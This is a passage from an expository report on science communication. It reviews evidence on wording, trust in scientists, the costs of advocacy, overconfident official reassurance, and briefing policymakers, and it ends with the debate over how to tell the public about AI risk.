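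Scientists could exploit these findings by presenting every dispute as a shared range, but that would fail the test for honest emphasis if the dispute affects the decision. The two hydrologists can instead state together what they agree on, give both estimates, and explain why they differ, such as by how much heavier each expects winter rain to become. Residents can then see which specific question the experts disagree on. This is harder when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, as experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe do (see "Briefing governments about AI risk").

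### Jargon, structure and citations

Readers can also misunderstand a message that contains no numbers. *How to Communicate Science to the Public?* (König, Altenmueller and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest guide to wording. It is a systematic review of 171 publications containing 246 studies of written science communication.

The review supports replacing technical terms with everyday words, or explaining them where no everyday word will do. Readers of simpler texts felt they understood more and could use the information better. In some studies they were also more willing to act on the evidence or to support government action. The evidence is mixed on whether they actually learned more, and a person can find a text easy and still misread it. Plain language can also make a scientist seem less expert, because some readers expect jargon from scientists.

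Familiar words with a technical meaning are easier to overlook than obvious jargon. A patient may take a "positive" result for good news. After a "hundred-year flood", a resident may conclude that the town is safe for decades, although the term means a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year.

Evidence suggests that clear structure, such as short sentences and subheadings, helps readers understand a text and feel that they understand it. Citing publications or experts can increase trust and willingness to act, but it also makes a text harder to follow. A leaflet can keep some of the benefits of citation and stay fairly readable by naming one or two sources in the text and listing the rest at the end. The review also favours a neutral tone, since aggressive language generally puts readers off and enthusiasm can backfire. It found that words such as "might" lower readers' confidence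 in a claim, which is appropriate for weak claims but misleading for strong ones.

These recommendations rest on less evidence than the number of publications suggests. König and colleagues made a recommendation when at least two independent studies agreed on at least one outcome and few or none contradicted them. They counted statistically significant results instead of estimating average effects, so a communicator can't tell from the review whether cutting jargon matters more than adding subheadings. Many of the studies were small, and about 90% of those that compared separate groups raised some concern about bias, most often because the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. The review covered only written texts, and König and colleagues assume that the advice also holds for a scientist speaking at a public meeting.

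## Trust in the messenger, advocacy and false reassurance

Residents can understand every figure a hydrologist gives them and still not believe her. They can't check her model of the river, so they have to judge her instead. Researchers usually divide this judgement into four parts. Competence is how well she knows her subject, and integrity is whether she would report a result she disliked. Goodwill, or benevolence, is whether she cares what happens to the residents. Openness is whether she listens to objections and shows people her data.

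The same speaker can do well on one of these and badly on another. Residents may accept that an engineer from the company hoping to build the barrier knows a lot about barriers, but doubt that he would tell them if they didn't need one. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that people trust speakers less when the speakers seem to serve their own interests, and may trust them more when they speak against those interests. The heads of AI companies, who warn about their own products, don't fit clearly into either group (see "Messages about AI risk for the public"). People may also doubt the motives of speakers who have no product to sell. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23% of Americans thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time.

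### How much people trust scientists

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people online between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust on average. This counts against the common claim that the public has lost trust in scientists, although a single survey can't show whether trust used to be higher.

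| Quality | Average, 1 to 5 | Share of people who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78% think scientists are qualified to do high-impact research |
| Integrity | 3.58 | 57% think most scientists are honest |
| Goodwill | 3.55 | 56% think most scientists care about people's well-being |
| Openness | 3.33 | 42% think scientists pay attention to others' views |

Cologna and colleagues suggest that scientists who want more trust should be more receptive to feedback and more transparent about their funding and data. This is reasonable advice, but their survey doesn't test it. Although openness scored lowest, people deciding whether to follow a warning may care more about honesty.

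Most respondents (83%) agreed that scientists should communicate with the public. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should advocate specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in policymaking. About a quarter gave a neutral answer to questions like these, so support for advocacy is probably closer to half than to three-quarters. Right-leaning and conservative people were less supportive.

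People with a degree trusted scientists very slightly more than others, and trust was no higher in countries with better science literacy. Both findings are further evidence against the deficit model. In the United States, liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did, but in most countries there was no clear link between politics and trust.

The rankings of countries are less reliable than the global average, because the same answer can mean different things in different countries. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, rescored the data to allow for this, but could do so for only two of the four qualities. In their ranking, 62 of the 68 countries moved up or down, typically by about three positions. A link that Cologna and colleagues had reported between low trust and populist attitudes to science also disappeared.

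### Views of AI scientists

Americans think less of AI scientists than of scientists in general, according to Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable.

| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
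| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Do not cause unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all items | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Ratings of AI scientists did not improve between February 2024 and February 2025, even as more Americans took up AI tools.

The survey doesn't show how people would react to a scientist who warns about AI. Someone who thinks AI scientists are building something with unintended consequences might find such a scientist more believable than their colleagues, or might distrust the whole profession. The small gap between liberals and conservatives is more encouraging for anyone giving a warning, because it suggests that neither side had come to see the subject as the other's cause. This could change quickly, and the figures are nearly two years old.

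### What advocacy costs

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear for their credibility. Whether they ought to recommend them is a separate, ethical question, but experiments can test the fear. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 Americans a biography of an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about climate change. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) lists the six versions of the post:

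1. a recent scientific finding
2. the risks and effects of climate change
3. the pros and cons of several policies
4. a general call for action
5. a call to limit emissions from coal-fired power stations
6. a call to build more nuclear power stations

Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes the loss as slight. The coal post was just as specific, so people seem to have reacted to the policy he recommended, not to his recommending one.

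This was a mild test. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article by one of the researchers, notes that participants never saw the interview and that Wilson said nothing partisan. Conservatives found him less credible whatever he posted. About 200 people read each version, so the experiment would usually have missed a loss of credibility smaller than about d = 0.2.

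Beall and colleagues, including Kotcher, then tested other topics. They had 2,453 Americans read an opinion piece in which Dr Wilson either only described a danger or also proposed a law to address it. Some of the proposed laws were mild and would warn people, while others were controversial and would regulate them. For flu, the mild law required signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the controversial one required every American to get a flu shot each year. The table shows how each proposal changed Wilson's credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with describing the danger alone.

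| Subject | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 (not significant) | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 (not significant) |

Of the eight proposals, only compulsory flu shots lowered his credibility, while three raised it. These differences seemed to depend partly on whether readers thought he wanted to serve the public.

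Protest carries more risk to scientists' credibility. In one experiment in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, people rated activist scientists as slightly less competent than others. The losses were larger in a second experiment, where people rated the expertise of scientists who took part in disruptive activism lower, found their results less credible and trusted their whole field less.

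Schneider thought that scientists had a duty to admit their values, but two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that doing so may also reduce their credibility, depending partly on whether the audience shares those values. Even if it does, scientists may still owe people that honesty.

### A journal endorses a candidate

In October 2020 *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, endorsed Joe Biden for US president. In summer 2021, Zhang told half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

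Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. These effects are larger than any in the climate trials. When Zhang offered them articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, 37% of the control group asked for *Nature*'s, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Their trust in American scientists in general fell by about 0.15 standard deviations. Biden supporters hardly changed their views of *Nature*, and neither group detectably changed its opinion of the candidates.

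Trust fell most among Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to take sides. This fits an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, described by Beall and colleagues, in which a persuasive message raised trust in climate scientists when people expected scientists to persuade and lowered it when people expected them only to inform. Pielke objected to stealth advocates on principle, and these results add a practical reason for scientists to be open about their advocacy.

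In 2024, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin reanalysed Zhang's data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. They confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature* but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists in general had fallen. Nobody yet knows how long the effect lasts, since Zhang surveyed people only once. The experiment also can't show how much trust the journal lost in 2020, because many voters probably never heard about the endorsement.

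On this evidence, a scientist loses little trust when she calls for action in general or backs a policy that her audience doesn't mind. She loses more when she backs something they strongly oppose, joins a disruptive protest or sides with a political party, and the people who stop listening may be the ones she most needed to reach. The hydrologist can probably recommend the flood barrier safely, but she would be unwise to recommend a candidate for mayor, even one who promises to build it.

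### Reassurance beyond the evidence

Scientists and officials can also lose trust by declaring something safe when they don't know that it is. The best-known British example is BSE, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that vets identified in cattle in 1986. In 1989 an expert committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged that BSE was most unlikely to affect people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. The public heard much more about the reassurance than the warning. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, and the chief medical officer said that everyone could eat British beef safely. In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had probably caught a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease from BSE. This new form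 has killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

The official inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote. But the inquiry called the reassurance campaign a mistake, and found that the public felt betrayed in 1996. That finding is good evidence that people lost trust in what the government said about risk, but it doesn't show how many did or for how long. Beef sales also fell steeply, but people had reason to avoid beef whether or not they trusted ministers.

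In early 2009 a long series of small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local technician alarmed residents by predicting a large one. Such a series raises the chance of a large earthquake for a few days, but most series end without one. On 31 March a government commission of experts met in the city and concluded that a large earthquake was unlikely, though nobody could rule it out. That day Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. Seismologists reject this reasoning. He also agreed when the reporter suggested that people relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some survivors testified that their families usually went outdoors after a tremor but had stayed in that night because of the reassurance.

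In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. The case concerned how the scientists had assessed the risk and what the public had heard about it, though many newspapers abroad reported it as a failure to predict an earthquake. An appeals court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and gave De Bernardinis a shorter sentence. The evidence that people lost trust comes mainly from survivors and bereaved families, so it can't show how far trust fell among Italians in general.

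The third case is the early advice on masks in the Covid-19 pandemic. In February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said masks were "NOT effective" at keeping the general public from catching the virus, and that health workers needed them. At the time, trials of masks against flu had been inconclusive, and scientists did not know how often people without symptoms spread the new virus. Adams could have said that the benefit to the public was uncertain and that hospitals should come first. In early April the government began to recommend cloth face coverings. Anthony Fauci, its best-known expert on infectious diseases, later said that fear of a shortage had been one reason for the earlier advice. People could then reasonably suspect that officials had adjusted what they said about the science to protect the supply.

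Americans' trust in scientists fell during the pandemic. *Informal Education is Essential to Physics* (2025) cites a Pew survey in which 76% of Americans trusted scientists to act in the public's best interest, ten points fewer than before Covid-19. But Pew measured 87% in late April 2020, after the advice on masks changed, so the change in advice did not cause an immediate fall. It may have done harm later, when people cited it in arguments over vaccines and lockdowns, but these surveys can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the pandemic. The vaccine experiment described earlier is better evidence that overconfidence reduces trust, because it randomly assigned whether the first message admitted uncertainty.

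People remember all three cases because the reassurance failed. Reassurances that turn out to be right don't lead to inquiries, so we can't tell from these cases how often overconfidence does damage, but we can see how officials could have protected themselves. In 1990, a minister could have said that the risk from beef seemed remote, that scientists could not exclude it, and that the government had therefore banned the riskiest parts of the animal from food. That minister would have had much less to take back in 1996.

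### Whether messages can raise trust

Researchers have tested few ways of raising trust directly. *Preregistration* (2026), the plan for a megastudy on trust in climate scientists, cites a few interventions that raised trust in other scientists, such as short biographies and infographics about how science works. It also cites a set of messages tailored to American conservatives that failed to raise trust.

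The megastudy compares 20 messages chosen from more than 100 proposals. Some explain peer review or show how well old climate models predicted warming. One points out that insurance companies rely on climate projections, another quotes former sceptics, and three use chatbots. The main outcome is an average of participants' ratings of climate scientists' competence, integrity, goodwill and openness. Participants can also give money to the American Meteorological Society or sign up for a climate scientist's newsletter. The researchers registered the plan in April 2026, before collecting any data, so it contains no results.

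The researchers plan to question the control group and the people who received the five most effective messages again about a week later, to see whether the gains last at least that long. This will not fully correct for luck in the ranking, because a group that by chance had more trusting people the first time will still have them a week later.

The plan also covers belief in climate change and support for climate policies. In surveys across 55 countries, trust in climate scientists was the strongest measured predictor of both, but people may trust climate scientists because they already accept climate change. If a message substantially raises trust but not support for climate policies, campaigners will have less reason to treat trust as the way to change policy.

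## Getting evidence used by policymakers

Residents may trust the hydrologist and want the flood barrier, but the council decides whether to build it. Like anyone else, policymakers (elected representatives, officials and their staff) can misread a number or distrust a speaker. They also have less time for any one subject, and they answer to voters or superiors.

### How officials differ from the public

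In 1971 the Texas House of Representatives unanimously passed a resolution praising Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control". A member had proposed it as a prank on his colleagues. Zelizer (2018) tells this story in *Legislating while Learning*, along with some more serious ones. In 2017 a US senator complained that he had received a 479-page tax bill a few hours before the vote. In West Virginia, legislators who meant to give teachers a smaller pay rise passed the wrong version of the bill and gave them the full one.

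According to the research Zelizer reviews, legislators have far too much information and don't know what to trust, so they rely on committees, staff and better-informed colleagues. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which over half of US state legislators valued research highly but less than a quarter said they had access to good research. Most state policymakers also say they are more likely to skim a report than read it in full. A scientist may therefore do better to brief the aide who handles the subject, or a colleague whom other legislators follow, than to send the representative a long paper.

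Elected officials also want to know what voters think, but they often don't know. In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in 2008 and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. A councillor deciding on the flood barrier might learn as much from a poll of her ward as from another study of the river.

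### Policy windows and the uses of research

The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that a policy becomes possible when officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. He called these short periods policy windows. The town's engineers may have had a design for the barrier for years. Then the high street floods, a new mayor wants a popular project, and the council will listen for a few months. A hydrologist who starts her study after the flood may not finish it until the council has moved on to schools.

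Kingdon's account explains past decisions better than it predicts when the next policy window will open, but it does suggest preparing early. When British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone loss in 1985, chemists had been studying the problem for a decade and governments were already negotiating.

Officials who receive research in time may do several different things with it. Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, use a common classification:

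- Instrumental use means deciding with the help of research, as when the council sets the barrier's height from the hydrologist's estimates.
- Conceptual use means understanding a problem differently, as when councillors begin to see floods as a result of where the town builds its houses.
- Tactical use means justifying a position, as when a councillor who already wants the barrier quotes the hydrologist in a speech.

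Tactical use of evidence can be honest, since a councillor may accurately quote a hydrologist who is right. But it makes citations hard to interpret, because an official who cites a study may have made up his mind before seeing it.

### How officials weigh a new result

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether officials want research. At conferences in Brazil, 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors, guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their town. Each then received 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn what a real study had found. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth roughly $36. Officials who saw a result moved their guesses about a third of the way towards it, though 28% did not change theirs.

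Whether a third of the way is too little or too much depends on how precise the study is. If an official's uncertainty and the study's errors both follow a bell curve, the ideal rule is

new belief = old belief + k × (result − old belief)

k = (prior sd)² / ((prior sd)² + (standard error)²)

The prior sd is the standard deviation of the official's belief before seeing the study, and the standard error measures how far chance typically moves the study's result from the true effect. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study reports 10 points. If the study's standard error is 2, k is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, and she should expect 7.5 points. If the standard error is 6, k is 4/(4 + 36) = 0.1, and she should expect only 5.5.

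An official who ignores precision might use a k of 0.3 for both studies and expect 6.5 points either way. She would give too little weight to the precise study and too much to the imprecise one. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, call this variance neglect. They questioned 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, at the banks' headquarters and by video. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme before and after seeing invented results. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the participant expected, and how wide the confidence intervals were.

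Participants moved their estimates further towards good news than towards equally bad news, and they responded less to the width of the intervals than they should under the ideal rule. In a simulation with six new studies, someone with both biases expected an effect of 4.5 points, modestly above the 4.1 that an unbiased person would expect. The biased person was also too sure of this estimate, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

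The evidence for these biases is uneven. The good-news effect was no longer significant when Vivalt and Coville kept only answers with a k between 0 and 1, and variance neglect was significant in just one of their three main tests. Only 21% of the participants were policymakers. The rest were aid agency staff and researchers, who showed similar biases. But policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain about the programmes than researchers did, although they knew less about them.

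Hjort and colleagues found no sign that Brazilian officials favoured good news, which leaves that bias in doubt. Their results do support the finding on precision, because officials gave more weight to larger studies but the increase was far too small. Ideally, the weight people give a study, relative to their earlier belief, grows in proportion to its sample size. This relative weight should therefore have been 10.9 times as high for a Colombian study with 1,420 participants as for a Jamaican one with 130, but it was only 1.8 times as high.

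Officials give some weight to uncertainty. In another part of Vivalt and Coville's experiment, participants helped decide how to divide a small sum of real money among cash transfers, school meals and further research. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to the transfers and 5.7 points more to research.

Presenting evidence in a different format may help. Vivalt and Coville asked 877 online workers how many of 100 tokens they would pay for results that varied in precision and in how they were described.

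| | Most precise result | Least precise result |
|---|---|---|
| What the ideal rule would justify | 39.8 tokens | 4.9 tokens |
| Offer when the description gave a 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Offer when it gave the equivalent sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |

Workers would also pay more for a 99% interval than for the equivalent 95% interval, even though the two contain the same information. The workers were not officials, and sample size is an incomplete guide to a study's quality, since a large study can be badly designed. Still, briefing writers could easily give the number of participants beside the interval, and state outright when a result is too imprecise to change anyone's mind much.

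### Fact sheets and meetings

Changing an official's estimate does not necessarily change what she says or does in public. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Scott and colleagues tested SCOPE, a cheap way of getting research to legislators. They randomly assigned 3,034 US state legislators on health committees to receive fact sheets by email and 1,016 to receive none. Over about a year, the first group and their staff received up to 75 short emails, each in the name of a researcher who would answer questions. The team chose many of the topics, which included masks, drug use and domestic violence, after asking legislative staff what they were working on.

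Legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more social media posts that mentioned Covid-19 and used research language (95% confidence interval 4% to 48%). The raw averages over sixteen months were 1.59 posts per legislator, against 1.36 in the comparison group, a difference of about one post for every four legislators. Around 70% of legislators wrote no such posts.

Such posts have some value, because many people got their information about the pandemic from politicians. But the researchers identified research language by searching for phrases such as "data shows" and did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a post saying that data shows masks are useless would have counted as a success. Most of the extra posts used concepts such as risk factors and disparities, which also appeared in the fact sheets, so some legislators may have learned little more than vocabulary. The legislators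 also wrote fewer posts about producing or sharing new research, perhaps because they thought there was enough already.

Each fact sheet led, on average, to two substantial exchanges between its author and a legislator or staff member, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify. There is no comparable figure for the control group, but this result is more promising because a legislator who asks a scientist to testify is closer to using her work than one who posts about risk factors.

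Crowley and colleagues tested meetings between researchers and policymakers in a trial with 96 offices in the US Congress and 226 researchers. Programme staff asked each office what evidence it needed for its work on children and families, then trained the researchers, matched them with offices and arranged meetings. The control offices received only publicly available research resources.

In the six months after the programme began, about 23% more of the matched offices than of the control offices introduced a child or family bill containing research language. Bills are a better measure than posts because they can become law, but they have a similar weakness, since a bill could qualify by calling for a new study without using any existing one. Most bills in Congress also die in committee.

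Matched offices also valued research for understanding issues 7% more highly than control offices did (p = 0.04), but there was no significant difference in how highly they valued it for making decisions or justifying positions. With three comparisons, the one significant result could be due to chance. The researchers seem to have benefited too. Those in the programme kept up their contact with policymakers during the trial, while contact declined in the control group.

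### Who gives the briefing

Some trials have measured whether legislators publicly back a particular bill. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports an experiment in a southern US state legislature, where a caucus on veterans' issues offered briefings on randomly chosen bills. In the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes holding these meetings himself, with about 75 legislators. Legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill (add their names in support) if they had been briefed on it. Fewer than one in ten cosponsored a typical bill, so the gain was about 5 percentage points.

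One briefing criticised a bill for a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard it were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. They were therefore not just doing a visitor a favour. But the briefings widened divisions, because they won over legislators already inclined to support a bill and not those inclined against it. This may still be consistent with Coppock's finding that people on both sides move in parallel, because cosponsoring is a yes-or-no act. If every legislator became slightly more favourable, only those already close to signing would sign.

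*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether it matters who briefs legislators. In the same kind of trial, a legislative staffer briefed some legislators, and a citizen advocate who was a disabled veteran gave others the same information. Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the bills when they had no briefing, 13.5% after hearing from the advocate and 26.7% after hearing from the staffer. Part of the staffer's advantage came from the bills he happened to be assigned, and adjusting for this reduced his effect to about 4 percentage points. In three further trials in a northern state, professional lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research on education funding and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly any did, whether or not they had received the research.

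Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists. This fits the evidence that people put less trust in speakers who seem self-interested. But the first trial compared only one advocate with one staffer, who may also have differed in charm, and the tweets were so rare that the other three trials could have missed small effects. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which lobbyists won support by taking legislative staff to dinner but not by meeting them in the capitol, so the setting may matter too.

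A university scientist is neither a lobbyist nor a member of staff, and none of these trials shows whether legislators would see her as more like one or the other. She can improve her chances by working through a legislature's own research service or a bipartisan caucus, and by pointing out the flaws in proposals she likes, as the caucus did.

### A policy that mayors adopted

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Hjort and colleagues' second experiment. They could run a randomised trial because Brazil has 5,570 municipalities whose mayors have real power, although the National Academies committee had doubted that such trials could be used to study effects on policy. At a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter described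 trials of such letters, including one in Peru in which a simple reminder raised compliance by 10%, and the mayors received a short printed summary.

Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the control group, 32% used reminders. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the gain per invitation was about 4 points (0.38 × 10.3).

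Tax officials, who had not been at the session, reported about the same increase in use of the letters as the mayors did, and the officials' beliefs about the letters had also become more accurate. This makes it less likely that mayors claimed to use the letters just to please the interviewer. It is less clear that the research itself persuaded the mayors. They may only have learned that such letters exist, or they might have adopted them on a recommendation alone. Mayors who could not run again were about as likely as others to attend and to adopt the letters, which suggests that winning the next election was not their only motive.

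Reminder letters are unusually easy to adopt because they cost little, bring in money that mayors badly want, and offend hardly anyone. Hjort and colleagues chose them partly for these reasons, and they warn that evidence may not lead as readily to policies that are expensive or politically sensitive.

### What each party cites

On sensitive subjects, politicians may not consult the same research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang) traced the scientific papers cited in about 49,000 documents from US congressional committees and 191,000 from think tanks with a political leaning. The share of documents that cite science rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020. But documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees, and left-leaning think tanks were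 over five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones.

The two sides also cite different papers. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that only 6.7% of cited papers appeared in documents from both sides. The figure is low partly because many papers receive too few citations to be likely to reach both sides, but it would have been about 14% if party had made no difference. Shared papers were relatively common on public finance, health costs and drug prices, and scarce on environmental governance, race and inequality.

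Differing priorities explain part of the gap, but it persists when both sides write about the same subject. Furnas and colleagues compared two think tank papers on the minimum wage. The left-leaning paper cited research on who gains from a higher wage, and the right-leaning one cited research on lost jobs. Of the 62 studies cited, one appeared in both papers.

Trust may also play a part. In a survey of about 3,500 congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and others who work in or around government, 96% of Democrats trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Both groups trusted scientists more than their own party's voters did. Another possibility is that American scientists, most of whom are Democrats, study more of the questions that Democrats want answered.

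Citations cannot show which party makes better use of evidence, because a committee may learn from research it never cites, or cite research only to justify what it has already decided. The Brazilian officials did not tend to discount results that contradicted their beliefs, so the problem may be which studies reach politicians more than how they read them. If so, scientists could help by putting the findings that each side cares about into one document. For example, a briefing on the minimum wage that covers both incomes and jobs gives each side a reason to read it and makes it harder to quote only half the evidence.

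Furnas and Wang found that the papers both sides cite tend to be older and much more influential among scientists. Think tank documents that cite such papers are also cited more often in later policy documents. These are only correlations. Scientists issuing a new warning cannot wait twenty years for their paper to become that influential, so they may have to rely on the reputation of an established institution, for instance by asking a national academy to review the evidence.

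### Contested and costly policies

None of these trials tested whether evidence can persuade a government to do something expensive that organised groups oppose. The trial with veterans' bills came closest. One bill would have cost the state money by cutting income tax for disabled veterans, and business groups opposed another that encouraged paid leave on Veterans Day. But few American politicians want to be seen voting against veterans, and the trial measured whether legislators would add their names to a bill, which is much easier than funding it.

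A flood barrier could take a large part of a town's budget for years. The landowners whose view it blocks will hire their own engineer, and councillors will hear from him the following week. The framing experiments suggest that his testimony would reduce the hydrologist's advantage, but nobody has randomly assigned officials to hear one side or both on a costly decision. People who brief governments about AI risk also have to warn of a disaster that has never happened (see "Briefing governments about AI risk"), and the trials don't show how officials respond to such warnings. The Brazilian mayors could look at what reminder letters had done in Peru, but no similar trials exist for an unprecedented disaster.

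Researchers could measure a step closer to these decisions without waiting for a final vote. They could offer briefings to a random half of several hundred flood-prone towns and record how many towns in each half pay for a detailed design within two years. A council that pays for a design has given up other uses of that money, even though it has not yet agreed to build anything.

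## Messages about AI risk for the public

Politicians pay attention to what voters want, and most Americans want their government to keep AI under control. The figures come from a September poll by the Associated Press news agency and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation. People in both parties were worried, and few people thought either party had an advantage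 in handling AI.

### Wide concern, low priority

These answers don't show how AI ranks against other issues, because people rated each goal separately and could call all of them important. In a June 2025 survey, the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, asked for a ranking from about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others.

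AI may rank higher now. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. But a voter may oppose a data centre near her home because of her electricity bill, so her opposition is poor evidence that she worries about losing control of AI.

Many people are concerned about AI even though the issue has low salience. In the Seismic survey, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, so about as many people worry about the catastrophic risk as about the everyday ones. The difference is that people generally think a catastrophe is unlikely.

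Support for action on extinction risk from AI looks very strong in some polls. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a poll that YouGov ran in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. Of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreeing with such a statement commits people to nothing, and the question didn't cover what they would give up for it.

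### The dispute over jobs, children and extinction

Campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe mostly agree that the public should care more about AI, but they disagree about what to tell people. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction, but they would lead with its effects on jobs and children. They hope that voters who demand action on everyday harms will make AI a higher political priority, and that governments will then deal with the larger risks as well.

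Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for not leading with extinction. They argue that people shut out reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The first reason is weak, since it rests on terror management theory, whose best-known experiment failed to replicate. The second may explain why people doubt forecasts of very rapid progress, but a speaker can warn of a danger without giving a date. The third is more plausible. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample, since it moved the public although nobody had lived through such a war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered bombed cities. If they are right, a real event involving AI could strengthen a warning more than a better slogan would.

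They also point to online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement on the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are an imperfect measure, because someone who reads and believes a headline about extinction has little reason to search for the phrase on Google.

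Nate Soares takes the opposite view in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He is MIRI's president and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thinks listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, and will take extinction seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious, serious threat. He also thinks timid proposals undermine the warning. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, more or less asked companies for annual safety reports. Soares argues that asking for reports looked suspicious if the bill's supporters really believed everyone might die, and that politicians took the bill for an attempt to protect established companies from competition.

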